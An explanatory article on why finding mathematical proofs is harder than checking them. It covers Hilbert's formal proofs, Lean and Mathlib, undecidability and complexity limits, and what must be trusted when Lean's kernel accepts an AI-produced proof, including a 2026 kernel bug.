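# Why mathematical proof search resists simple verification, and what it would take to automate it

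## What a mathematical proof is and how it can be checked

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given certain assumptions. Even if a computer confirmed that each of a trillion pairs of even numbers has an even sum, the claim that every such pair does would still need a proof. Mathematicians call a statement with a proof a theorem, and a statement that many believe but nobody has proved a conjecture. For most of the history of mathematics, people found proofs, and other people read them and decided whether to believe them. Programs that check proofs date back to the late 1960s, and in 2026 AI systems found proofs for problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Checking proofs was much easier to automate than finding them, provided the proofs were written in a suitable form.

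### Hilbert's definition

That form is about a century old. In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed treating a proof as an object in its own right, a pattern of signs on paper. Hilbert (1927), in *The Foundations of Mathematics*, begins by turning every mathematical statement into a formula, made of letters and a few logical signs such as ⇒ for "implies". Some formulas serve as axioms, the starting points that need no proof. The only rule of inference is that from a formula S and a formula S ⇒ T, one may write down T. One may also replace a letter throughout a formula with another formula, which is called substitution. A proof is then a list of formulas, ending with the theorem, in which every entry either is an axiom, perhaps after substitution, or follows by the rule from two earlier entries.

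Two of Hilbert's own axioms are enough for a complete example:

```
Axiom 1:   A ⇒ (B ⇒ A)
Axiom 2:   (A ⇒ (A ⇒ B)) ⇒ (A ⇒ B)
```

From them one can prove that A implies A:

```
1.   A ⇒ (A ⇒ A)                     axiom 1, with A in place of B
2.   (A ⇒ (A ⇒ A)) ⇒ (A ⇒ A)         axiom 2, with A in place of B
3.   A ⇒ A                           from lines 1 and 2, by the rule
```

To check this proof, a reader must confirm that line 1 matches axiom 1 sign by sign after the substitution, that line 2 matches axiom 2 in the same way, and that line 2 consists of line 1, an arrow and line 3. The reader doesn't need to know what A stands for, or even what "implies" means, so a careful clerk or a short program could do the checking. This is what Hilbert meant when he called a formalised proof a "concrete and surveyable object".

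Hilbert wanted formal proofs so that he could demonstrate that mathematics would never yield a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 ruled out such a demonstration in the form Hilbert had hoped for. Hilbert's definition of proof outlived his programme, but it did not describe what mathematicians actually write. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) calls mathematicians' boast of complete objectivity, which they based on Hilbert's definition, "a convenient lie" because, as far as Nesterov knows, nobody has ever tried to submit an article with proofs strictly in Hilbert's system. The main reason is length. To prove in that system that the sum of two even numbers is even, one would first define addition step by step from the operation "next number", then derive the familiar laws of addition by induction, each in many small steps, and only then prove the result about even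 numbers.

### One theorem in two forms

A textbook proves the same theorem in two sentences. Let a and b be even, so that a = 2s and b = 2t for some integers s and t. Then a + b = 2s + 2t = 2(s + t), which is even.

This is a prose proof, meaning a proof written in ordinary mathematical language. It is correct, but it leaves things out. The reader has to know what "even" means, accept without explanation that 2s + 2t equals 2(s + t), and see that s + t is an integer. Anyone can fill these gaps, but the gaps in a hundred-page research paper are larger, and perhaps only a few specialists can fill them.

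A formal proof leaves no gaps, and software made such proofs practical for real theorems. People write definitions, statements and proofs as code in a program called a proof assistant, which checks every step against fixed logical rules. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists the proof assistants Automath, HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (until recently Coq), Metamath, Mizar and Lean. Before AI, writing formal proofs took a lot of labour. For example, Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The project took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines.

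Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, which released it as open-source software. It is a programming language in which one can also state and prove theorems. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) notes that Lean is not an AI, although people build AI systems on top of it. Unlike Hilbert's logic, Lean's is a type theory, which assigns every expression a type and treats a type mismatch as a syntax error. The difference matters little to a mathematician used to set theory, and Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that gives translations in both directions between set theory and a theory of this kind.

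Here is the theorem about even numbers in Lean, adapted from a beginner's tutorial by ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The word `theorem` introduces a theorem, here named `sum_of_evens`. Each pair of parentheses contains something to take as given: `(a b : ℤ)` means "let a and b be integers", and `(ha : Even a)` means "assume that a is even, and call this assumption ha". The claim, `Even (a + b)`, comes after the statement's last colon. The sign `:=` separates the statement from its proof, and `by` begins a list of instructions for building that proof.

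Mathlib defines an even number as one of the form r + r, so the first `obtain` line unpacks the assumption ha into a number s and the fact hs that a = s + s. The second does the same for b, with t and ht. Then `use s + t` supplies s + t as the number that gives a + b when added to itself. Next, `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces a by s + s and b by t + t, which leaves the equation s + s + (t + t) = s + t + (s + t) to prove. Finally, `ring` proves it from the ordinary laws of algebra. If the writer had typed `use s` by mistake, the equation would have been s + s + (t + t) = s + s, and Lean would have reported an error.

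Instructions such as `rw` and `ring` are called tactics. Rothgang describes them as programs that write proofs. Lean follows the five lines of tactics after `by` to build the formal proof, which is a much longer object. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then accepts or rejects that object, regardless of how readable the five lines are. ZIB notes that a search command in Lean will suggest a one-line proof of the same theorem, which is correct but much harder to follow.

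In Lean, a writer can put `sorry` in place of everything after `by`, and the file will still compile, with a warning. The statement is then valid code but has no proof. In conversation, people use "theorem" for both the claim and its proof, which causes a good deal of confusion about computer-checked mathematics.

### Mathlib and autoformalization

The example is short only because Mathlib already contains the integers, the definition of `Even` and the laws that `ring` relies on. Any later proof can cite a result from Mathlib instead of proving it again. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started the library in 2017. By August 2026, by Rothgang's count, it held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors. Hales puts it at 2.5 million lines of code. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Mathlib covers most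 of an undergraduate degree, much of graduate school and selected research topics. Sixty reviewers look over contributions, and 28 of them can accept new material.

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate prose mathematics into a formal language. In the simplest case, a model reads a paper and writes both the statement and the proof in Lean. Taylor calls it "semi-autoformalization" when a person guides the definitions and statements and the model does the rest. The technique improved quickly. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. By May 2026, Hales reports, a group at Meta had translated a large part of 26 textbooks. Taylor, an analyst with little programming experience, recalls that formalizing a paper in February 2026 was far from trivial and that the resulting code was extremely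 poor. Nine months later, Taylor was sharing instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model could follow.

### Four tasks under one name

People who say that someone has "verified" a piece of mathematics may mean any of four quite different things.

They may mean that a program has checked a finished formal proof. This is the clerk's job from Hilbert's example on a larger scale, and it is fast. The Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a public comparison of checking programs, runs them on all of Mathlib, which is 112 million lines long in the low-level form they read. Several programs accept it, the fastest in 63 seconds.

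They may mean that somebody has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose the example had `a * b` in place of `a + b`, with the proof adjusted to fit. Lean would have accepted it, because the product of two even numbers is even, but it would have been a proof of a different theorem. Definitions can cause the same problem, and there it is harder to notice. Lean's official textbook defines an even number as one of the form 2 × b, while Mathlib uses r + r. Lean can prove the two definitions equivalent, but it cannot prove that either one captures what a schoolteacher means by "even", since that meaning is not in Lean. So a person has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the number theorist Kevin Buzzard's blog, makes this the first question to ask about any Lean code that comes with a paper.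 The reading is often not hard. After about ten hours of classes, Taylor could check with confidence that AI had formalized Taylor's own papers correctly.

Journal referees judge proofs written in prose. No rule fixes how large a step such a proof may take, so a step that a specialist finds obvious may be a gap to everyone else, and occasionally to the specialist too. Mathematicians also cannot redo all the work they build on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck" and observes that they get round it by relying on authors they know and journals they trust. Small errors get past readers of every kind. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, three have since been taken down because of a sign error. Xena notes that none of the three came with Lean code.

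Finally, they may mean that a result is new and worth having. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that journals judge papers on two separate questions, whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean does not address the second. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. It will also certify `sum_of_evens`, although Mathlib has contained that theorem for years. Searching Mathlib would show whether the library already has a result, but not whether the result was published in, say, a 1974 journal, or whether it is interesting.

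Checking a finished formal proof is simple in principle. It is harder to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, to check a proof written in prose, to judge whether a result is worthwhile and, before any of these, to find a proof. Even the three-line derivation of A ⇒ A shows why the search is hard. Checking it takes three comparisons, but finding it required someone to think of substituting A for B, when the rules allow any formula there and nothing in the axioms indicates which to choose. The corresponding step in the Lean proof is `use s + t`, which looks easy because the argument is familiar.

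As of December 2026, AI systems are proving famous open problems, often with Lean code. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's 722 papers included it. When Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, it "hardly caused a stir", according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The same post said that researchers now also use Lean as a time-stamp, posting the code to claim a theorem and writing the readable version afterwards. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, was released this way in November. The number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, published Lean code with a four-page note and no paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification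 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though no prose version had yet appeared.

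## Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

A program with no mathematical insight can find any formal proof that exists, if nobody minds how long it takes. It goes through every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and runs a proof checker on each:

```
for length = 1, 2, 3, ...
    for each string of that length
        if the string is a formal proof of S, print it and stop
```

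A program that checks every string in order of length will eventually find a proof of a statement if one exists, because only finitely many strings have any given length. But the search would take far too long even for the three-line proof that A implies A. That proof has 27 symbols, counting a separator between lines, from an alphabet of six: A, B, the arrow, two parentheses and the separator. At a billion strings a second, the program would spend about 6,500 years on the shorter strings and up to 32,000 more on those with 27 symbols. A better program would build only valid derivations, and a trained model could guide it towards promising ones, but the number of derivations still grows exponentially with their length.

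If S has no proof, the program never stops. Someone watching it run can't distinguish this from a search that will succeed tomorrow.

### No program decides provability

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the "decision problem" of finding a method that determines whether any given formula of logic is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no such method exists.

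To define "method", Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. A function f on the natural numbers is computable if some such machine, started with any number n on its tape, halts with f(n) on the tape. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that this definition covers every possible algorithm. It is not a theorem, but Nesterov knows of no counterexample that anyone has seriously proposed.

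In its modern form, Turing's argument is about whether programs stop. Suppose a program H could determine, for every program p and input x, whether p eventually stops on x. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own text. D runs for ever if H's answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, H's answer must have been no, which was wrong. If D runs for ever, H's answer must have been yes, which was also wrong. So H cannot exist.

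The same obstacle applies to proofs. Suppose a formal system can describe computations and proves no false statements of the form "program p stops on input x". If p does stop on x, we can turn the record of its run, step by step, into a proof of that statement. If p doesn't stop on x, the statement is false, so the system has no proof of it. A method for deciding whether statements are provable would therefore also decide whether programs stop, which no method can do.

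Running two searches at once, one for a proof of S and one for a proof of its negation, does not guarantee that either will succeed. By the first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list has a statement in its language such that neither the statement nor its negation has a proof. Gödel proved the first version of this theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936.

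Gödel argued differently, but a version of his result follows quickly from Turing's. If the double search always ended for statements of the form "p stops on x", it would decide whether programs stop, which Turing showed no procedure can do. So for some p and x the search never ends. This p must run forever on x, because if it stopped, the record of its run would give a proof that it stops, and the search would end. "p never stops on x" is therefore true, but the system cannot prove it.

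Gödel's theorem also applies to Lean's logic, which is stronger than ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) compare Lean's logic with ZFC plus the assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. They show that the two systems prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers (second-order arithmetic). Stronger axioms make more statements provable, but Gödel's theorem still applies.

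Not all of the unprovable statements are artificial. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it (both results assume ZFC is consistent).

### No computable limit on the length of a proof

It would help to know when to give up. A short statement might be expected to have a fairly short proof, if it has one at all, and then the search could stop after some calculable number of strings. Here is why no such number is available in general:

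1. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every provable statement with n symbols has a proof with at most f(n) symbols.
2. Given any statement S, count its symbols to get n, and compute f(n).
3. Run the checker on every string with at most f(n) symbols. There are finitely many, so this ends.
4. If one of them is a proof of S, then S is provable. If none is, S is not provable, because a provable statement of this length would have had a proof among them.

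These steps would decide provability, but Church and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that, so f does not exist. Step 3 might take longer than the age of the universe, but the argument holds as long as it eventually ends.

Only finitely many statements have n symbols, so if we take the shortest proof of each provable one, there is a longest among these proofs. As n grows, its length outgrows every function that a program can compute. For example, if f(n) is 2 to the power n, or even a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below, then for some n there is a provable statement with n symbols whose shortest proof is longer than f(n). Someone searching for a proof therefore has no general formula for working out from the statement's length when to give up, which is one reason the difficulty of an open problem is so hard to predict.

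### Proofs of limited length

If the search is limited to proofs of S with at most n symbols, a program can always determine whether one exists by checking every string up to that length. But this quickly becomes too slow as n grows, because with an alphabet of six symbols, each extra symbol in the limit multiplies the work by six.

A method is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time method can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850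 lookups, one for each pair. Nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The P versus NP problem asks whether every question in NP is also in P.

The question "Does S have a proof of at most n symbols?" is in NP, with the proof as the evidence. This requires writing n so that it adds n symbols to the input, for instance as a row of n strokes. In ordinary digits, a limit of 10^100 takes only 101 characters to write, and no program could read a proof of 10^100 symbols in time polynomial in 101.

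The question is also NP-complete for standard theories such as ZFC and Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers, which means that one can translate every question in NP into it in polynomial time. In Fortnow's example, one can write the claim "this network contains 300 people who are all friends" as a formal statement C. If such a group exists, C has a proof that lists the 300 people and checks each pair. One can calculate in advance a limit on the length of this proof that is polynomial in the size of the network. If no such group exists, C is false, and a consistent theory of this kind has no proof of it. A fast method for limited-length proofs would therefore also settle the question about friends. For any other question in NP, the proof would contain the evidence and the steps for checking it.

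A fast method for deciding whether a statement S has a proof of at most n symbols could also be used to find one. One would ask whether any such proof begins with A, then whether any begins with B, and so on until the answer is yes, then keep that symbol and find the next one the same way. With an alphabet of k symbols, this takes at most about k × n questions.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

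In March 1956, before anyone had defined P or NP, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann to ask how many steps the best possible machine would need, in the worst case, to determine whether a formula has a proof of length n. Gödel thought that if the number were around n or n², mathematicians could leave their thinking about yes-or-no questions entirely to machines, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 recounts in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

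Gödel's reason was that one could then choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. If n is a million symbols, n² is 10^12 steps, which a computer performing a billion steps a second would finish in about 17 minutes. The incompleteness theorem would still hold, but a statement whose shortest proof is too long for anyone to read is of little use to a mathematician. Gödel made one exception, for the choice of axioms.

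No reply from von Neumann is known, and the letter attracted wide attention only in the late 1980s. By then Stephen Cook had independently posed the P versus NP problem in a 1971 paper. Its title, *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, shows how close the problem's origins were to Gödel's question. If P equals NP, some polynomial-time method answers that question, but not necessarily in n² steps. A method that takes n^100 steps is also polynomial-time, but it would be too slow to use.

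### Short proofs that are hard to find

No algorithm can quickly find a proof of a theorem whose proofs are all very long, so researchers in proof complexity require a search to be fast only when a short proof exists. They call a proof system automatable if some algorithm, given any provable statement, finds a proof in time polynomial in the length of the statement and of its shortest proof.

For ZFC, even this is impossible unless P equals NP. If such an algorithm existed, we could run it on the statement C about 300 friends and stop at the time by which it would have found a proof of the calculated length. If it had found none, we would know that the group does not exist.

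This argument depends on a theory rich enough to state that something exists. Resolution, a much weaker system, can't express C in this way. It works on clauses, which are lists of simple claims joined by "or", and it shows that a set of clauses cannot all be true. Its only rule is to take one clause that contains A and another that contains "not A", and to join what is left of them:

```
1.   A or B           given
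2.   not A or B       given
3.   not B            given
4.   B                from 1 and 2, removing A
5.   (nothing)        from 4 and 3, removing B
```

The empty clause on line 5 is a contradiction, so the three given clauses cannot all be true. Such a derivation is called a refutation. Resolution has only one rule, and its lemmas are no more complicated than a clause, so finding short proofs in it might seem easy. Resolution also matters in practice. Engineers check chip designs with satisfiability (SAT) solvers, which search for values that make a set of clauses true. When the most common kind of solver finds that no such values exist, its record of the search amounts to a Resolution refutation.

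Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that automating Resolution is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. They showed how to convert any set of clauses F, in polynomial time, into another set G that has a refutation of polynomial length if some assignment of true and false satisfies all of F, and only exponentially long refutations otherwise. An automating algorithm would find the short refutation quickly whenever there was one, so checking whether it had succeeded within a fixed time would show whether F was satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem.

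G is roughly a claim that F has a Resolution refutation of a certain limited length. If F has a satisfying assignment, one can refute this claim by using the assignment to trace a path through the supposed refutation, back from the empty clause towards the given clauses, until a contradiction appears. Without a satisfying assignment there is no such guide, and every refutation of G must be long. Proving this is the hard part of the paper. The obstacle to finding a proof is therefore different from proof length, since a refutation of G may be short and easy to check and still be hard to find.

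### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

All of this assumes that the axioms are fixed. Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger system makes new statements provable and can also shorten the proofs of old ones, with no computable limit on how much shorter they can get. This result is called the speed-up theorem.

Gödel's methods can be used to construct a statement G that is true exactly when Peano arithmetic (PA) has no proof of G with fewer than 10^100 symbols. Suppose PA had such a proof. Then a calculation in PA would confirm that it is a proof of G, which would show that G is false, so PA would prove both G and its negation. Therefore, if PA is consistent, no proof that short exists, and G is true.

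PA does prove G, but only at enormous length, for instance by checking that no string with fewer than 10^100 symbols is a proof of G. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so formalizing the argument in the previous paragraph gives a ZFC proof of G that fits in an ordinary computer file.

Lemmas can have a similar effect without any new axioms. Around 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems in pure logic that have short proofs with lemmas, but whose proofs without lemmas grow like a tower of exponentials. A search that only breaks down the target statement will miss those short proofs. To find them, a search has to come up with intermediate statements, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

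### P versus NP after November 2026

P versus NP is still open, but in the autumn of 2026 AI systems settled two closely related questions, and the answers suggested different conclusions.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes every clause in a set true, when each clause has at most three parts. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in late October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. It is still far from polynomial time, so the results on limited-length proofs and on Resolution, which depend only on P versus NP, are unaffected.

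OpenAI's algorithm is also a long way from any practical use. According to the computer scientist Stefan Szeider in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the version that achieves OpenAI's main bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could hold an input of that size.

The other result is about the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It compares two formulas for a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have many more terms, but the two formulas still differ only in the determinant's minus signs. There is a fast method for the determinant, but the best known method for the permanent of an n-by-n grid takes about 2^n steps. An algebraic circuit is a computation built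 only from additions and multiplications, and Valiant conjectured that no such circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent. This conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP, where VP contains the polynomials with polynomial-size circuits and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent.

Progress had been slow. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) records that by October 2026 mathematicians had ruled out polynomial-size circuits of constant depth, meaning those with a fixed number of layers of operations. For unrestricted circuits, 新智元 puts the best earlier bound for the permanent at around n² log n.

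On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture within hours of each other, both with Lean code. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof shows the circuits need size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, and that OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound is far below 2^n but eventually exceeds every polynomial, because n^k equals 2^(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes every fixed multiple of log n.

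Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why this does not settle P versus NP. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, and some questions that are hard for logical circuits are easy for algebraic ones. For example, random inputs can be used to test whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, but the corresponding question is NP-complete for even very simple logical circuits. The goals also differ, since an algebraic circuit must produce the right polynomial, while an ordinary program only needs the right output on each input. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), which builds on the November proofs, needs separate machinery for the latter case.

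Experts disagree about how close a proof that P ≠ NP is. Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the October refutation, and raised it to 96 after the algebraic result. A day later, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now felt a proof "is not far", because OpenAI had proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^(9/4) steps and no fewer. He had never expected a lower bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Fortnow, writing on Computational Complexity on 3 December, also believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Such a proof has to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he sees no good approach to that.

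One of Fortnow's readers objected that people could once have dismissed the Kepler conjecture in the same way, since its proof had to rule out every arrangement of spheres. That seems a fair reply to the general argument. But the November results on the permanent and matrix multiplication are about algebraic computation, so they don't refute Fortnow's more specific point that nobody has a technique for computation in general.

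### Worst cases and ordinary theorems

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would reveal little about how hard it is to find the proofs that mathematicians want, because all of the theorems in this section concern the worst case. Church and Turing showed that no single method works for every statement, but there are methods that work for every statement in certain large families. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave a procedure that decides every statement about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication, and Alfred Tarski later found one for the algebra of real numbers.

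NP-hardness has the same limitation. Even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers and neural networks could, in Fortnow's words, "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Fortnow had argued in June, in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that AI and other advances already provide most of the good consequences of P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

The statements that require long proofs, such as G above, are mostly ones that logicians constructed for that purpose. Mathematicians tend to choose problems that connect with what they already know, so these problems may well be easier than random statements of the same length. No theorem guarantees this, and we can't determine from the limits in this section how hard a particular conjecture is to prove.

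The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is equivalent to the statement that a program which searches for a counterexample, and stops only if it finds one, will never stop. Turing's argument shows that some true statements of this form have no proof in a given system. Until Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, nobody could rule out that it was one of them.

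## How Lean checks a proof and what must be trusted

The Lean code that proves the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long. It was released on 20 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities announced a day later that it was correct. Nobody could have read it in that time, so they relied on programs to check it. Such programs can have bugs, and in July a false proof had passed both Lean's kernel and an independent one. How much to trust the result for the Riemann hypothesis depends on which parts of the software must work correctly and which can fail without letting a false proof through.

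### Statements as types and proofs as terms

Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of −5, for instance, is ℤ, the integers. Lean treats a statement as a type too, and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type, which Lean users call a proof term. What a proof term looks like depends on the statement:

- A proof of A → B ("A implies B") is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
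- A proof that something holds for every integer is a function that takes an integer and returns a proof for that integer.
- A proof that a number with some property exists is a pair, made up of the number and a proof that it has the property.

Hilbert needed three lines to prove that A implies A. In Lean the proof is a function that takes a proof h of A and hands it back:

```lean
theorem a_implies_a (A : Prop) : A → A := fun h => h
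```

A writer can also use tactics:

```lean
theorem a_implies_a (A : Prop) : A → A := by
  intro h
  exact h
```

Both versions produce the same proof term. Lean's elaborator turns the source code into this term. It works out what the notation means, fills in details that the writer left out (such as whether a plus sign adds integers or matrices) and runs the tactics. For the theorem about even numbers, it produces a function that takes a, b and the two assumptions, unpacks s and t, and returns a pair consisting of s + t and a proof of the equation. Most of that proof comes from `ring`.

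### What the kernel does

The kernel receives the statement and the proof term. It works out the type of the term, starting from the innermost parts, and compares the result with the statement. Three of its rules are enough for the example:

1. A variable has the type that the term declares for it.
2. If b has type B whenever x has type A, then `fun x => b` has type A → B.
3. If f has type A → B and a has type A, then `f a` has type B.

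In `fun h => h`, the variable h has type A, and so does the body, which is h. By rule 2 the whole term has type A → A, which is the statement being proved, so the kernel accepts the proof. The example doesn't use rule 3, which is Lean's counterpart of Hilbert's rule of inference.

For real proofs, the kernel also has to calculate, because two types can look different and turn out to be the same after a calculation. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* give the example of proving 2 + 2 = 4 with a tactic called `decide`. The proof term is tiny, and nearly all the work happens when the kernel evaluates it. Other tactics write out long chains of small steps. The length of a proof term is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to check.

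The kernel also has to process definitions of new types. Many of these are inductive, meaning they list the ways to build an object. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of a natural number, and the kernel derives the principle of induction from this definition. Inductive definitions are harder to handle when the new type appears inside another type, such as when a tree is defined as a label and a list of smaller trees. Lean users call these nested inductive types.

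Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe Lean's design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms" in *Lean*, notes from a lecture at MIT. A tactic may contain a bug, and an AI may write a proof that no person can follow. If the resulting term is wrong, the kernel should reject it, so a faulty tactic can at worst waste time.

This reasoning covers the proof but not the statement. The elaborator also translates the statement the user writes into the formal one that the kernel checks, and Lean lets users redefine notation. A library could in principle give the plus sign a new meaning, and the kernel would then correctly check a proof of a different statement from the one the reader expects.

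### Axioms and unfinished proofs

In an editor, Lean puts a blue double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the mark appears even if the proof relies on another theorem whose proof is unfinished. This happens because Lean replaces `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, with an axiom named `sorryAx` that can prove any statement. A theorem that cites the unfinished one then has a complete proof, given that axiom.

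Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, work through a small case. The theorem is that √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2 when neither a nor b is negative. Their first proof of it contains no `sorry`, but it cites a lemma, that (√a − √b)² is never negative, whose own proof is `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes this sort of gap, because it lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Once Mickus and Petkevičius had proved the lemma, which took one line, the command listed only Lean's three standard axioms:

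- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes equivalent objects equal, as when one builds fractions out of pairs of integers and wants 1/2 and 2/4 to be the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice. It picks an element from any type that has one.

Any other name in the list needs an explanation. It may be an axiom that the writer added, in which case the theorem can be trusted only if that axiom can. It may also be `Lean.trustCompiler`, which means that Lean ran compiled code to do a calculation and accepted the answer without proof. Kernels that recheck the proof cannot repeat that calculation.

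The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change even if its written proof stays the same. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on a website that AI models write, gives a one-line theorem about remainders that needs two of the three standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and all three under 4.36.0. The list changed because the newer release produces a different proof of a routine fact in the background. This is harmless for most mathematicians, since they accept all three axioms.

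### Lean's logic and set theory

Even a perfect kernel would be useless if the rules it enforced were contradictory. The main evidence that Lean's rules are consistent is a model of its logic inside set theory, which Mario Carneiro described in 2019. The model interprets every type as a set. A true statement becomes a set with one element, a false statement becomes the empty set, and a proof of a statement becomes a member of its set. Since the empty set has no members, a false statement has no proof. The model requires ZFC and infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.

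It follows that Lean's logic is consistent if this set theory is. But a consistent theory can still prove false statements. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of ZFC plus an axiom stating that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, then so is this theory, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Its extra axiom is false, though, so a proof in the theory wouldn't persuade anybody.

The theorem that Lean and the extended set theory prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic is more useful than a proof of consistency alone. If a mathematician is shown a Lean proof that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two), the theorem guarantees that the extended set theory proves the same statement, with "natural number" translated as users of each system would expect. Second-order arithmetic can also express many statements about real numbers, but not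 claims about all functions from real numbers to real numbers. The theorem applies to the Riemann hypothesis in an equivalent form that mentions only whole numbers.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Problems with the kernel in 2026 came from its code, not its logic. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published Lean code, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found an exception. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

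de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had gone wrong. The kernel skipped a check on part of certain nested inductive definitions. Lean's elaborator did perform that check, so an ordinary user would never have run into the problem, but code that sent a definition straight to the kernel could avoid it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Everything follows from a false statement, so a kernel that accepts a proof of `False` will accept any theorem. Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a repair ready an hour later.

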